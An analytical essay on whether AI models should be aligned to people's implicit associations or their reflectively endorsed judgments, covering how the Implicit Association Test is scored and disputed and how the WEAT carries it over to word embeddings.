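# Implicit associations or reflectively endorsed judgments: which human representation should AI match?

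## Two human representations that a model could be matched to

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and an AI model, organise the same concepts in the same way. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers measure it, and some of them train models to increase it, using data from people as the standard. But one person can supply more than one standard. For example, a doctor doing a speeded sorting task might respond faster when words for women share a key with words for family than when they share a key with words for career. If a colleague later asks her whether women belong with family any more than men do, she might think about it for a while and say no. Both responses tell us something about how she connects the four ideas. A developer who wants a model to organise those ideas "as people do" has to choose which response the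 model should match, or the choice will depend on whichever data happen to be available.

A representation is the way a person or model organises concepts, which shows in what they treat as similar or connected. Some researchers doubt that intelligence depends on inner representations and prefer to study how an agent interacts with its surroundings. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their survey of the field, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2023, revised 2024), but pragmatically count a system's internal responses as representations to the extent that they play that role in its behaviour. This definition is enough for comparing people with models.

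Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The two know the same materials but sort them so differently that the alchemist would learn little from watching the chemist's experiment, and they would struggle even to tell each other what they value. A model that categorizes the world differently from its users may have the same trouble learning from them and communicating about values, which is a reason to match its representations to human ones.

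The alignment target is the human data, rather than the human mind, that a model is built or judged to match. Forty people's ratings of animal pictures are one target, and the same people's reaction times to those pictures are another.

Matching representations is also a different aim from matching answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that return the same ordered list by different routes. Two systems can likewise give identical answers from different internal organisations. Something similar happens with language models. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed fairly well with people's surface-level judgments about sentences, but substantially less well on the pattern of similarities among the sentences. So a model might answer the colleague's question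 just as the doctor did and still represent "woman" as close to "family" internally.

### Association, report and endorsed judgment

Discussions of bias usually run on two terms, implicit and explicit. The doctor's case needs three.

An implicit association is a link between concepts that shows in a person's fast or indirect responses, without anyone asking for their opinion. The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses differences in reaction time on a sorting task to estimate the strength of associations. The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who brought the term "implicit" into attitude research, described implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience", which makes them sound hidden from the people who have them. But *Extending the Implicit Association Test (IAT)* notes that researchers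 use "implicit" both for an indirect way of measuring and for an unconscious form of memory, and an indirect measure may detect something conscious. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites evidence that people can predict their own IAT results with high accuracy, and can even fake them. The definition therefore leaves awareness out, so the doctor may know that she has the association.

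An explicit report is what a person says when asked directly, whether or not they have thought it over. The questions researchers ask show that such a report is not necessarily the person's considered view. Salles, Awad and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias Among Health Care Professionals and Surgeons*, analysed the records of 42,991 health care workers who had taken a gender and career IAT online. The workers had also been asked how strongly they associated career with males and females, and how strongly they associated family with them. Each answer ran from 1 ("strongly female") to 7 ("strongly male"), and subtracting the family answer from the career answer gave a score between −6 and 6. The mean score was 1.43, which indicates an association of men with career and women with family, and the IAT reaction times showed the same association.

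The score of 1.43 is a self-report of an association, though Salles and colleagues call it by its usual name, explicit bias. Someone who thinks the link is unfair or false can still truthfully answer that they have it, so the score doesn't show how many of these people would defend what they reported.

Time pressure and the wish to look good can also make a report differ from a considered view. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* lists "speeded self-report" as an implicit measure, in which people answer a direct question with no time to think it over. The wish to look good may have affected answers in *Self-reported impacts one year after a brief health equity/implicit bias course*. Among the academic clinicians in that study, the IAT showed a slight average preference for White people, while the explicit race score did not differ reliably from zero. The same clinicians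 showed a gender-career association on the IAT and also reported it strongly when asked directly. Their near-zero answer about race may come from conviction or from knowing which answer is acceptable, and the score alone does not show which.

An endorsed judgment is one that the person still accepts after informed, unhurried reflection. A questionnaire item isn't enough to elicit one, because the person needs the relevant facts, some time and a chance to change their mind. An endorsed judgment need not be egalitarian or correct. Another doctor might reflect just as long and keep the link between women and family, which would then be his endorsed judgment as well as his association.

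A developer who distrusts reaction times and trains on survey answers instead gets explicit reports, which are not necessarily judgments that people endorse. These reports may be close to the implicit associations (as with gender in both samples of health workers), close to what people would say on reflection, or close to neither.

### How to score a match

A person's brain and a model's network have no matching parts, so researchers compare relations among items instead. They usually start with a set of $n$ items, which form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Each pair gets one number for how closely the person connects the two items, taken from ratings or an indirect task, and another computed from the model's internal vectors for those items. The alignment score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers.

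Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis, and they usually write the lists as matrices of dissimilarities. In one early use, researchers showed monkeys and people the same pictures, recorded the monkeys' neurons with electrodes and scanned the people's brains. They then checked whether pictures that produced very different responses in one species also did so in the other. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) counts the method among the core techniques for comparing people with models.

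A common choice is the rank correlation, which replaces every number by its place in the list. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of pair $i$ in the two lists, with means $\bar r$ and $\bar s$, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. It uses only the order of the items in each list, so it can compare a list derived from reaction times with one derived from distances between vectors.

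In this invented example with four items (woman, man, career and family), the doctor's speeded responses yield the association target in the table, and her considered answers yield the endorsed target. Higher numbers mean a closer connection, and the closest pair has rank 6. Tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Association target | Rank | Endorsed target | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
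| woman–man | .8 | 6 | .8 | 6 |
| woman–family | .7 | 5 | .3 | 2.5 |
| man–career | .6 | 4 | .3 | 2.5 |
| career–family | .3 | 3 | .5 | 5 |
| man–family | .2 | 2 | .3 | 2.5 |
| woman–career | .1 | 1 | .3 | 2.5 |

Suppose a model's list is identical to the association target. It scores 1.0 against that target. Against the endorsed target, the numerator is 7.5 and the denominator is $\sqrt{17.5 \times 12.5} \approx 14.8$, so the model scores about .51. A model that copied the endorsed target would score 1.0 against that target and about .51 against the association target, so each model's score changes only because the human data change.

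Most of that .51 comes from the woman–man pair, which ranks first in both targets and contributes 6.25 of the 7.5. The contributions of the other five pairs nearly cancel out.

Other scoring rules give similar results but differ in detail. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, using rank correlation, Pearson correlation and triplet agreement. Pearson correlation uses the numbers themselves, so it takes account of the size of the gaps between them; it is .49 for the two targets. Triplet agreement ignores size and considers only which of two items is closer to a third. Four items give twelve such comparisons. The two targets agree on six and contradict each other on two, for example on whether career is closer to man or to family. On the other four, the endorsed target has a tie where the association target places one of the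 two closer. Those four are the gendered comparisons: whether woman and man are each closer to family or to career, and whether career and family are each closer to man or to woman.

The choice of items matters at least as much as the formula. If we add copper and zinc to the invented example, connected to each other at .9 and to each of the four old items at .05 in both targets, there are fifteen pairs, and the rank correlation between the association target and the endorsed target rises from .51 to .97. The doctor's two views of women and careers are as far apart as before, but the correlation rises because the targets agree on the nine added pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn more generally that measured alignment can depend dramatically on the dataset. A high score over a broad vocabulary is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has matched associations or endorsed judgments,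 and one has to look at the pairs where they differ.

Developers can also use a score as a training objective, holding the human data fixed and adjusting the model to improve the score. Rank correlation is poorly suited to this because a small change in the model's numbers usually leaves the ranks unchanged, so developers use a smoother measure, such as the squared difference. In the example, if a model starts with the endorsed values, training it towards the association target would raise woman–family from .3 to .7 and lower woman–career from .3 to .1, which is an improvement if the association target is the right one.

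### Which humans, and which of their representations

The doctor with exactly two lists is a simplification; the doctor surely has more, and any target is a selection from them. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context, which is hard to reconcile with fixed distances between concepts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) sets his argument beside Robert Nosofsky's 1986 finding that distances predict people's judgments very well once each context can reweight the dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept much of this, and write that representational similarity analysis forces researchers to treat one representation, or an average within one participant, as the canonical one.

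Time is one of the things that determine which human representation an experiment elicits. Human vision keeps processing an image after the first glance, and the result can become more accurate. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that some networks may therefore resemble people under time pressure without resembling people who can take as long as they like. The journal version of the survey, by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), keeps the remark. This is close to the doctor's case, but the proposed remedy is a technical one, which is to present the material to both systems as similarly as possible and randomise the rest. This gives a fair measurement of whichever representation the experimenter has chosen to elicit. The parallel with vision is also incomplete. A longer look at a blurry photograph tends to give a person a more accurate idea of what is in it, but a judgment about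 whether women belong with family can't be checked against a photograph.

The survey's section on risks briefly discusses ethics. Muttenthaler and colleagues worry that closely aligned models may be harder to tell from people. They also call it "paramount to consider which systems (e.g., which humans)" designers align a model towards, and what biases could follow from a choice that designers may have made without noticing. This advice is sound, but it covers only which people to choose, not which of each person's representations to use. A developer could follow it exactly, recruit a panel that mirrors the population in every respect, and still have to choose between two lists from each member.

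The remaining question is whether a model should match the associations people have or the judgments they endorse after reflection. In the four-item example, a model that puts woman and family at .7 accurately reproduces people's associations, but that value is an error to correct if the target is their endorsed judgments.

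## How the Implicit Association Test works and what its scores are worth

Psychologists use the IAT more than any other implicit measure, so a developer who wants a model to match people's associations will probably start from IAT scores. Each score comes from a sorting task that takes five to ten minutes. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than two decades about how much we can infer about a person from their score.

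### The task, block by block

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the test with a thought experiment. Suppose you see male and female faces in one task and male and female names in another, and have to say "hello" to the male ones and "goodbye" to the female ones in both. Mixing the two tasks is easy. If you have to switch the responses for names but not for faces, the mixture becomes hard, and you will slow down or make mistakes. How much you slow down measures how strongly you connect the names with the faces.

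The race version of the test replaces the spoken words with a left and a right key. It has five steps:

1. First names appear one at a time. The person presses the left key for names that Americans recognise as Black (Latonya, Ebony) and the right key for names they recognise as White (Meredith, Heather).
2. Words appear instead. The left key is for pleasant words (lucky, honor) and the right key is for unpleasant ones (poison, grief).
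3. Names and words alternate. Black names and pleasant words share the left key, while White names and unpleasant words share the right key.
4. The names appear alone again with their keys swapped, so White names go left and Black names go right.
5. Names and words alternate again. White names now share the left key with pleasant words, and Black names share the right key with unpleasant ones.

Only the two mixed steps count towards the result, and half the participants do them in the opposite order. If someone is faster when White names share a key with pleasant words than when Black names do, researchers infer that they associate White with pleasant more strongly than Black with pleasant. The doctor's test has the same form, with women and men in place of the names, and family and career in place of the pleasant and unpleasant words.

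Greenwald and his co-authors first tried the method on associations that nearly everyone has. Thirty-two students sorted flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons, together with pleasant and unpleasant words. They were faster when flowers or instruments shared a key with pleasant words than when insects or weapons did. The difference averaged 223 milliseconds (ms) for students who did the faster pairing first and 129 ms for those who did it second, so block order alone changed the result by almost 100 ms.

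In a second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames. Each group found it easier to pair its own group's names with pleasant words. The effect was larger among students who were more immersed in their ethnic culture through family, friends and language, and the fitted lines implied an effect of about zero for a student with no immersion.

In the third experiment, 26 White students took the race version and were on average 179 ms faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a questionnaire they filled in privately, 19 of the 26 rated Black and White people equally or Black people higher, but only one had an IAT result in favour of Black names. Across five questionnaires about race, the average correlation with the IAT was .14. Greenwald and colleagues concluded that the test may reveal preferences that people disavow. They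 also acknowledged that the students might have favoured the White names because those names were more familiar to them.

An IAT result is a single relative number, and this limits its use as an alignment target. The doctor's association target in the earlier four-item example had six values, one for each pair. As a rough model, her IAT result depends on four of them:

$$(\text{woman–family} + \text{man–career}) - (\text{woman–career} + \text{man–family}) = (.7+.6)-(.1+.2) = 1.0$$

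Someone with values of .9, .4, .1 and .2 would also get 1.0. The doctor's endorsed target gives 0, but so would values that put both women and men close to family (.7 each) and far from career (.1 each). The woman–man and career–family pairs don't affect the result. A developer can therefore use the doctor's IAT result to check whether a model shows the same contrast, but can't use it to work out her value for each pair.

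### From reaction times to a D score

People who respond slowly in general tend to show larger differences between the two pairings, whatever their associations, so raw milliseconds are a flawed measure. In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) compared scoring rules on tens of thousands of tests from a public website and recommended one that researchers call the D score. By then the usual test had seven blocks, including a practice block of 20 trials and a test block of 40 for each pairing. The D score uses all four of these blocks.

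The scorer first deletes any response slower than ten seconds, and drops anyone who answered in under 300 ms on more than a tenth of the trials, since they were probably pressing keys without reading. For each wrong answer, the scorer substitutes the average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 ms. Then

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_6-M_3}{S_{3,6}}+\frac{M_7-M_4}{S_{4,7}}\right)$$

where $M_k$ is the person's mean time in block $k$. Blocks 3 and 4 are the practice and test blocks for one pairing, and blocks 6 and 7 are those for the other. $S_{3,6}$ is the standard deviation of the person's own times over blocks 3 and 6 together, and $S_{4,7}$ is the same for blocks 4 and 7.

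Suppose, using just one pair of blocks for simplicity, that the doctor averages 700 ms when women share a key with family and 850 ms when they share one with career, and her times have a standard deviation of 300 ms. Her score is 150/300 = 0.5. A slower colleague might average 1,400 and 1,700 ms with a standard deviation of 600 ms. His difference is 300 ms, twice as large as hers, but his score is also 0.5. On the website data, this kind of scoring cut the average correlation between IAT results and general slowness from .16 to about .04.

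Greenwald and colleagues also treated correlation with what people said when asked directly as one of the two most important criteria for choosing a score. They reasoned that the strength of an association contributes to both measures, so a more accurate implicit score should correlate more highly with explicit reports, just as a more accurate measure of height should correlate more highly with weight. The new score raised the average correlation from .35 to .44. Their reasoning may well be right, but it means that they chose the standard measure of implicit association partly because it agreed with explicit reports.

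The agreement between IAT scores and self-reports varies a great deal by topic. With the new score it was .79 for the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000, .36 for race, .25 for gender and science, and .17 for age. A developer aligning a model's view of politicians would get a similar ranking of people from either kind of data, but for age the two rankings would be only weakly related.

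### One person and a thousand people

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated. Within a single sitting, the D score is fairly reliable. Greenwald and colleagues (2003) correlated scores from two separate sets of each person's trials, and the correlation averaged .62 over the four tests, with .57 for race. A whole test is more reliable than its parts, and if the parts are equal halves, the standard correction, $2r/(1+r)$, raises .62 to .77.

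Scores from separate sittings agree less. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between first and second tests at about .5. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median once has a two in three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two if the two scores were unrelated. Part of what the test measures consistently in one sitting apparently does not last until the next.

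For judging one person, a retest correlation of .5 is poor. Suppose scores in the doctor's profession have a mean of .35 and a standard deviation of .4. The standard error of her own score is then

$$.4\sqrt{1-.5}\approx .28$$

and a 95% interval around her 0.5 runs from about −.05 to 1.05. At one end she has no association between women and family, or a very slight one in the other direction. At the other end she has a very strong one. For a group, the errors largely cancel. The mean of 1,000 doctors has a standard error of only $.4/\sqrt{1000}\approx .013$, so a researcher could estimate it to within about .03.

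The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has used the first half of this calculation to criticise Project Implicit, which runs the public test site and tells visitors that they have, say, a "slight" or "strong" preference. In *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*, a post on his blog Replication Index, he argues that honest margins of error would span several of those labels and in many cases include the opposite preference. Project Implicit's executive director, Amy Jin Johnson, replied that the site doesn't claim its interpretations are valid, and that a committee has expanded its explanations of the feedback since 2022. She didn't dispute the size of the margins.

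So a developer could use a large group's average IAT score as a fairly precise target, but an individual's score would be a very rough one. A model personalised to the doctor's single test would mostly copy noise.

### Whether scores predict what people do

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to bear on. The dispute centres on three meta-analyses, which pool correlations from many studies. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in the third part of *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, covered every area in which anyone had used the test, including shopping and drug use. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, covered only race and ethnicity. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, covered behaviour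 towards any social group. The last two means in the table are those Schimmack gives on Replication Index.

| Meta-analysis | Size | Mean correlation | What it counted as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | 122 reports, 14,900 people | .274 | Actions, judgments and physiological responses in nine areas of life |
| Oswald and colleagues | 5,433 people | .148 | Six kinds of response to racial and ethnic groups: treatment of others, subtle behaviour such as posture, ratings of people, political preferences, reaction times and brain activity |
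| Kurdi and colleagues | 217 reports, 36,071 people | .097 | Responses to any social group, including allocation of resources, plus outcomes such as health and academic performance |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for. That share falls from about 7.5% to 2% and then to 1%. However, the meta-analyses measured different things, so the table doesn't show the test getting steadily worse. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) point out that for racial discrimination alone, the 2009 mean correlation was .236 for the IAT and .117 for self-report. This finding made the IAT look especially useful, because it seemed to predict behaviour better than questionnaires where people have most reason to hide their views.

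Oswald and colleagues doubted that finding for two reasons. The 2009 analysis had averaged all the results from each sample into one number, even results as different as a brain scan and a vote. When Oswald's team separated the kinds of behaviour, IATs predicted every kind poorly except brain activity, and did no better than simple questionnaires. They also thought the questionnaires in the IAT studies were unusually weak, since these had correlated with behaviour at no more than about .12, while earlier meta-analyses of explicit prejudice had found .24 and .26. If the questionnaires had performed that well, the IAT would not have beaten them in any area. Oswald's team conceded, though, that the behaviours may have been too varied for any questionnaire to reach .24. In a supplement they also alleged coding errors, such as a study of Germans and Turks that the 2009 analysis had counted under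 Black–White relations.

Greenwald and his co-authors replied in 2015 that small correlations can still produce a lot of discrimination when they add up over many people or occasions. Suppose 10,000 managers each decide on one applicant, and half of them reject theirs. If the managers are split at the median IAT score, a correlation of .1 means that 55% of the high scorers reject their applicant and 45% of the low scorers do. The high scorers then make 500 more rejections than the low scorers. But an applicant who used the score to guess one manager's decision would be right 55 times in 100.

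The rejoinder, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, still concluded that the scores "are not good predictors" of discrimination. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Oswald's team asked whether the test can identify who will discriminate, and with correlations of this size it can't. Greenwald's side is asking about total discrimination across a society. On that question, I find Schimmack's objection on Replication Index more important. A correlation doesn't establish that the associations cause the 500 extra rejections. High scorers might also hold more openly prejudiced views, for example, and those views could be the cause.

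Kurdi and colleagues, whose group includes Greenwald and Banaji, found that the correlations varied widely with study design. They averaged .37 where researchers had set out to study the link between implicit measures and behaviour, used the standard test, and measured behaviour that was closely related to the association and relative in the way the test is (for example, how someone treats a Black person compared with a White person). Where studies lacked these features, the average was .02. Some studies used far-fetched pairings, such as racial attitudes and tobacco use. The two averages come from only 13 and 6 estimates, so .37 is better read as what a good study might find than as a typical result. In their model, implicit and explicit measures also contributed separately to predicting behaviour (.14 and .11), which is some evidence that an IAT score contains information a questionnaire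 misses.

Unreliable measurement is another reason for weak prediction. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{test}}\times \text{rel}_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

If the real correlation between association and behaviour is .3, and both measures have a reliability of .5, researchers will observe a correlation of .15. This is close to Oswald's figure, though it doesn't show that the real correlation is .3. Part of a score may also come from the way people handle the task. Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura proposed in 2001 that people simplify the sorting by watching for whatever stands out. If unpleasant words and unfamiliar names both stand out, using one key for both is easy, whether or not the person associates their meanings.

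A better test of whether associations drive behaviour is to change the associations and see whether behaviour changes too. Forscher, Lai and their co-authors (2019) pooled studies that had tried this. The interventions could change scores on implicit measures, but those changes did not account for changes in behaviour or in explicit measures. Noise might hide a real link here too, and the interventions might have changed how people did the task without changing the associations. Still, the result gives a developer no reason to expect that people's behaviour follows their IAT scores, or that a model with the same associations would copy that behaviour.

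### What a score represents

Reis-Dennis and Yao (2021), in *‘I love women’*, cite the philosopher Edouard Machery for a broader criticism, that implicit tests yield conflicting and anomalous data. For example, different implicit tests of the same bias often disagree. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, notes that they correlate only modestly, and that scores on the race IAT are weakly related to errors in a task where people identify weapons. If the tests all measured one stable attitude, they should agree more closely. Michael Brownstein, Alex Madva and Bertram Gawronski have defended the tests by dropping the claim that they measure a stable attitude. In their view, implicit measures "reflect what is going on in a person's mind in a given moment", which depends on both the person and the situation. That would explain the low retest correlations, but it also makes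 a score a less obvious choice for anyone who wants to copy a person's lasting organisation of concepts.

The original interpretation is that the score measures a personal attitude, meaning an association that belongs to the person. The website's explanations, which Greenwald and colleagues quoted in 2003, distinguished this from endorsement by saying that many people with an automatic preference for White people "are not prejudiced", because they don't approve of it. On this reading, the doctor's association between women and family is part of how she organises concepts, and the test is a noisy measure of it. Testing her many times and averaging the results would reduce the noise. A developer would then have a usable estimate of one contrast in her representation, even if she rejects the association on reflection.

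Mandelbaum agrees that implicit biases are something in the person, but he argues that they are unconscious beliefs with the structure of a sentence, such as "Black males are dangerous", rather than associations. An association, he argues, changes only when experience changes, for example when two things stop occurring together. If you always think of beer at ten in the evening, a good argument against doing so won't stop you. He thinks arguments and evidence can directly change implicit biases, and concludes that the biases aren't associations. His case depends heavily on the change being direct, because an argument might also lead someone to notice different examples or rehearse different thoughts, and so change an association through experience. Mandelbaum also says that assuming a single mental structure behind all implicit bias is an idealisation, and probably a false one.

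If he is right, a list of similarities leaves out the important part, which is the beliefs behind them. A closeness of .7 between woman and family could come from the belief that women ought to look after families, or from the belief that people unfairly expect them to. These beliefs support opposite conclusions about whom to promote. A model could match the doctor's .7 and still encode the wrong belief. To represent her properly, a developer would have to find out what she infers from the connection, which an IAT can't measure.

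Reis-Dennis and Yao question whether the gap between test scores and self-reports is real, because the scores may express explicit prejudice that the questionnaires miss. Most studies measure explicit prejudice by asking how "warm" people feel towards a group or which group they prefer. A man who believes that women should be revered but lack the aptitude for public office can sincerely say that he feels warm towards women. His questionnaire would look egalitarian and his fast responses would not, so a researcher would diagnose an implicit bias at odds with his views, even though his fast responses fit those views. Reis-Dennis and Yao don't claim that most test-takers are like him, only that the usual questionnaires can't rule it out.

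Schimmack makes a statistical version of this point, reporting that the correlation between the race IAT and self-reports rises from about .2 to .8 after correction for measurement error. Greenwald and colleagues' 2003 correction for the same test gave only .47, probably because it compared two parts of the same test and so counted anything peculiar to the IAT as part of the attitude. Comparing different implicit tests removes that component. If the true figure is nearer .8, the associations and explicit reports that an AI might match are much closer than raw scores suggest, at least for race. For the man with the pedestal, the association may even be his endorsed judgment, in which case a developer who corrected it towards his polite questionnaire answers would be moving away from what he thinks.

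This explanation does not fit African Americans well. They report more warmth towards their own group than White Americans do towards theirs, but their average score on the race IAT is close to zero. It seems unlikely that so many of them hold open prejudices against their own group that the questionnaires missed. Some psychologists have concluded that they have unconsciously absorbed a low opinion of their group. In a preprint on Replication Index, Schimmack and Alicia Howard compared several implicit measures, including some that score each group separately, and found that what the measures had in common indicated positive attitudes among African Americans towards their own group. Schimmack and Howard suggest that the race IAT brings cultural stereotypes to mind, which push everyone's score in the same direction.

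In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that a score mostly reflects which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, and that this depends on what a person regularly encounters. For example, someone who works in a hospital where most of the senior doctors are men sees men in senior roles all day. Her score will change with what she has recently seen or heard, while the average for the hospital, or the country, stays much the same because its inequalities do. This would explain why individual scores are unstable and group averages are not. It also fits the students in 1998 whose preference for Korean or Japanese names was stronger the more immersed they were in the culture.

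The stable averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because averaging would steady the scores just as well if each person had a fixed attitude and the test measured it badly, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 doctors. To tell whether scores reflect a fixed attitude or a person's surroundings, researchers need to know whether one person's scores, averaged over many days, settle on a value particular to that person or move towards the local average. Evidence of immersion in a culture doesn't answer this question either, because a culture can leave lasting attitudes in the people who grow up in it.

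If the bias of crowds account is right, a developer who matches a model to average IAT scores is copying a feature of a place, and the doctor's own score is one small sample of that feature. The data would still be useful to someone who wants a model to represent which ideas a society tends to associate. But they would be a poor guide to how the doctor herself associates women and men with family and career, and moving to a different hospital could change the score the model is meant to match even if her views stayed the same.

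## How the test was carried over to word embeddings

If average IAT scores mostly reflect the ideas people keep encountering, as the bias of crowds account holds, the same associations should appear in what people write, and a researcher could find them without testing anybody. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported doing this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They took the word lists from published IATs and replaced the reaction times with distances between words in standard word embeddings. Their method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), became the most common association test for word embeddings.

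### Words as vectors

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that tend to occur near it. "Nurse" and "doctor" get similar vectors because they occur near similar words, even if they seldom appear side by side. Caliskan and colleagues used vectors from GloVe, a program that counts which words occur together within a ten-word window. Its makers had run it on about 840 billion words of web text, which produced 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different words.

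The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or .96, and it is still .96 if the first vector is doubled to (6, 8).

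Unlike an IAT, the embedding lets a developer get a value for every pair of words, like the six values in the doctor's association target, because any two words in it have a cosine.

### From four sets of words to one score

The test needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. In the career test, $X$ contains eight male names (John, Paul), $Y$ eight female names (Amy, Joan), $A$ eight career words (executive, salary) and $B$ eight family words (home, parents). Each name $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to the career words than to the family words:

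$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the average scores of the two sets of names, in units of the standard deviation of all the names' scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

If the only targets are "woman" and "man" and the only attributes are "family" and "career", the numerator of this fraction is the same contrast as in the doctor's IAT result.

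In another invented example, the two words in $X$ score .10 and .14, and the two in $Y$ score −.06 and −.02. The means are .12 and −.04, so they differ by .16. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about .095, so the effect size is .16/.095, or about 1.68. By the usual convention in psychology, anything above .8 is large. If all four scores are divided by ten, the means differ by only .016, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the effect size is still 1.68. A tiny difference in cosine can therefore give a large effect, as long as the words within each set have similar scores.

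The score also has a maximum, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) put at 2 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the paper. That is right if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of words instead of one less, in which case the example gives 1.94. On a scale that stops at 2, a score of 1.8 means that the two sets of words hardly overlap, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are.

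The last step is a permutation test, which asks how easily chance could produce the result. Its statistic is the sum of the scores in $X$ minus the sum in $Y$, which is .24 − (−.08) = .32 in the example. The researcher then divides the same target words into two equal sets in every possible way, $(X_i,Y_i)$, and finds the share of divisions with a larger statistic:

$$p=\Pr_i\left[s(X_i,Y_i,A,B)>s(X,Y,A,B)\right]$$

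Four words allow six divisions. None gives a value above .32, so the formula gives $p=0$. This is too low, because the real division is one of the six, and counting it gives 1/6. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 divisions, so counting the real one hardly changes $p$.

### What the 2017 tests found

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that concerned general social attitudes and had suitable word lists. They ran each test on GloVe and again on word2vec, a similar program whose vectors came from about 100 billion words of Google News. The table gives the effect sizes beside those from the original studies of people.

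| Association | IAT | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | .58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | .72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics male, arts female | .82 | 1.06 | .97 |
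| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −.08 |

On GloVe, all eight associations point the same way as in people, even though GloVe learned only from text. But the associations that are stronger in people don't tend to be stronger in GloVe. The rank correlation between the IAT and GloVe effect sizes is −.02. For example, the career and family test has the smallest effect of the eight in people and the largest in GloVe.

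Caliskan and colleagues warn that the IAT and WEAT figures aren't directly comparable. The IAT figure for career and family depends on how much about 39,000 online volunteers differ from one another, while the WEAT figure depends on how much 16 names differ. So the table is good evidence that text contains these associations, but no evidence that an embedding ranks them by strength as people do. A developer who wanted high representational alignment would also need the rankings to match.

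Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. The European American names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices. The support is indirect because it depends on the assumption that a name's closeness to words like "joy" and "peace" reflects an employer's willingness to interview someone.

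The comparison with employment statistics used a related method that scores each word separately. For each of 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues computed how much closer its word was to female terms than to male ones, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all those terms. The scores had a correlation of .90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was .84.

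So the cosines that reflect a stereotype also reflect facts about who does which job, and the score doesn't separate the two. This matters for the choice of target because the doctor might accept on reflection that most nurses are women and still reject the idea that women are better suited to nursing. If "nurse" lies close to "woman" in an embedding, that closeness is consistent with both the statistic and the stereotype.

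### What the analogy keeps and what it drops

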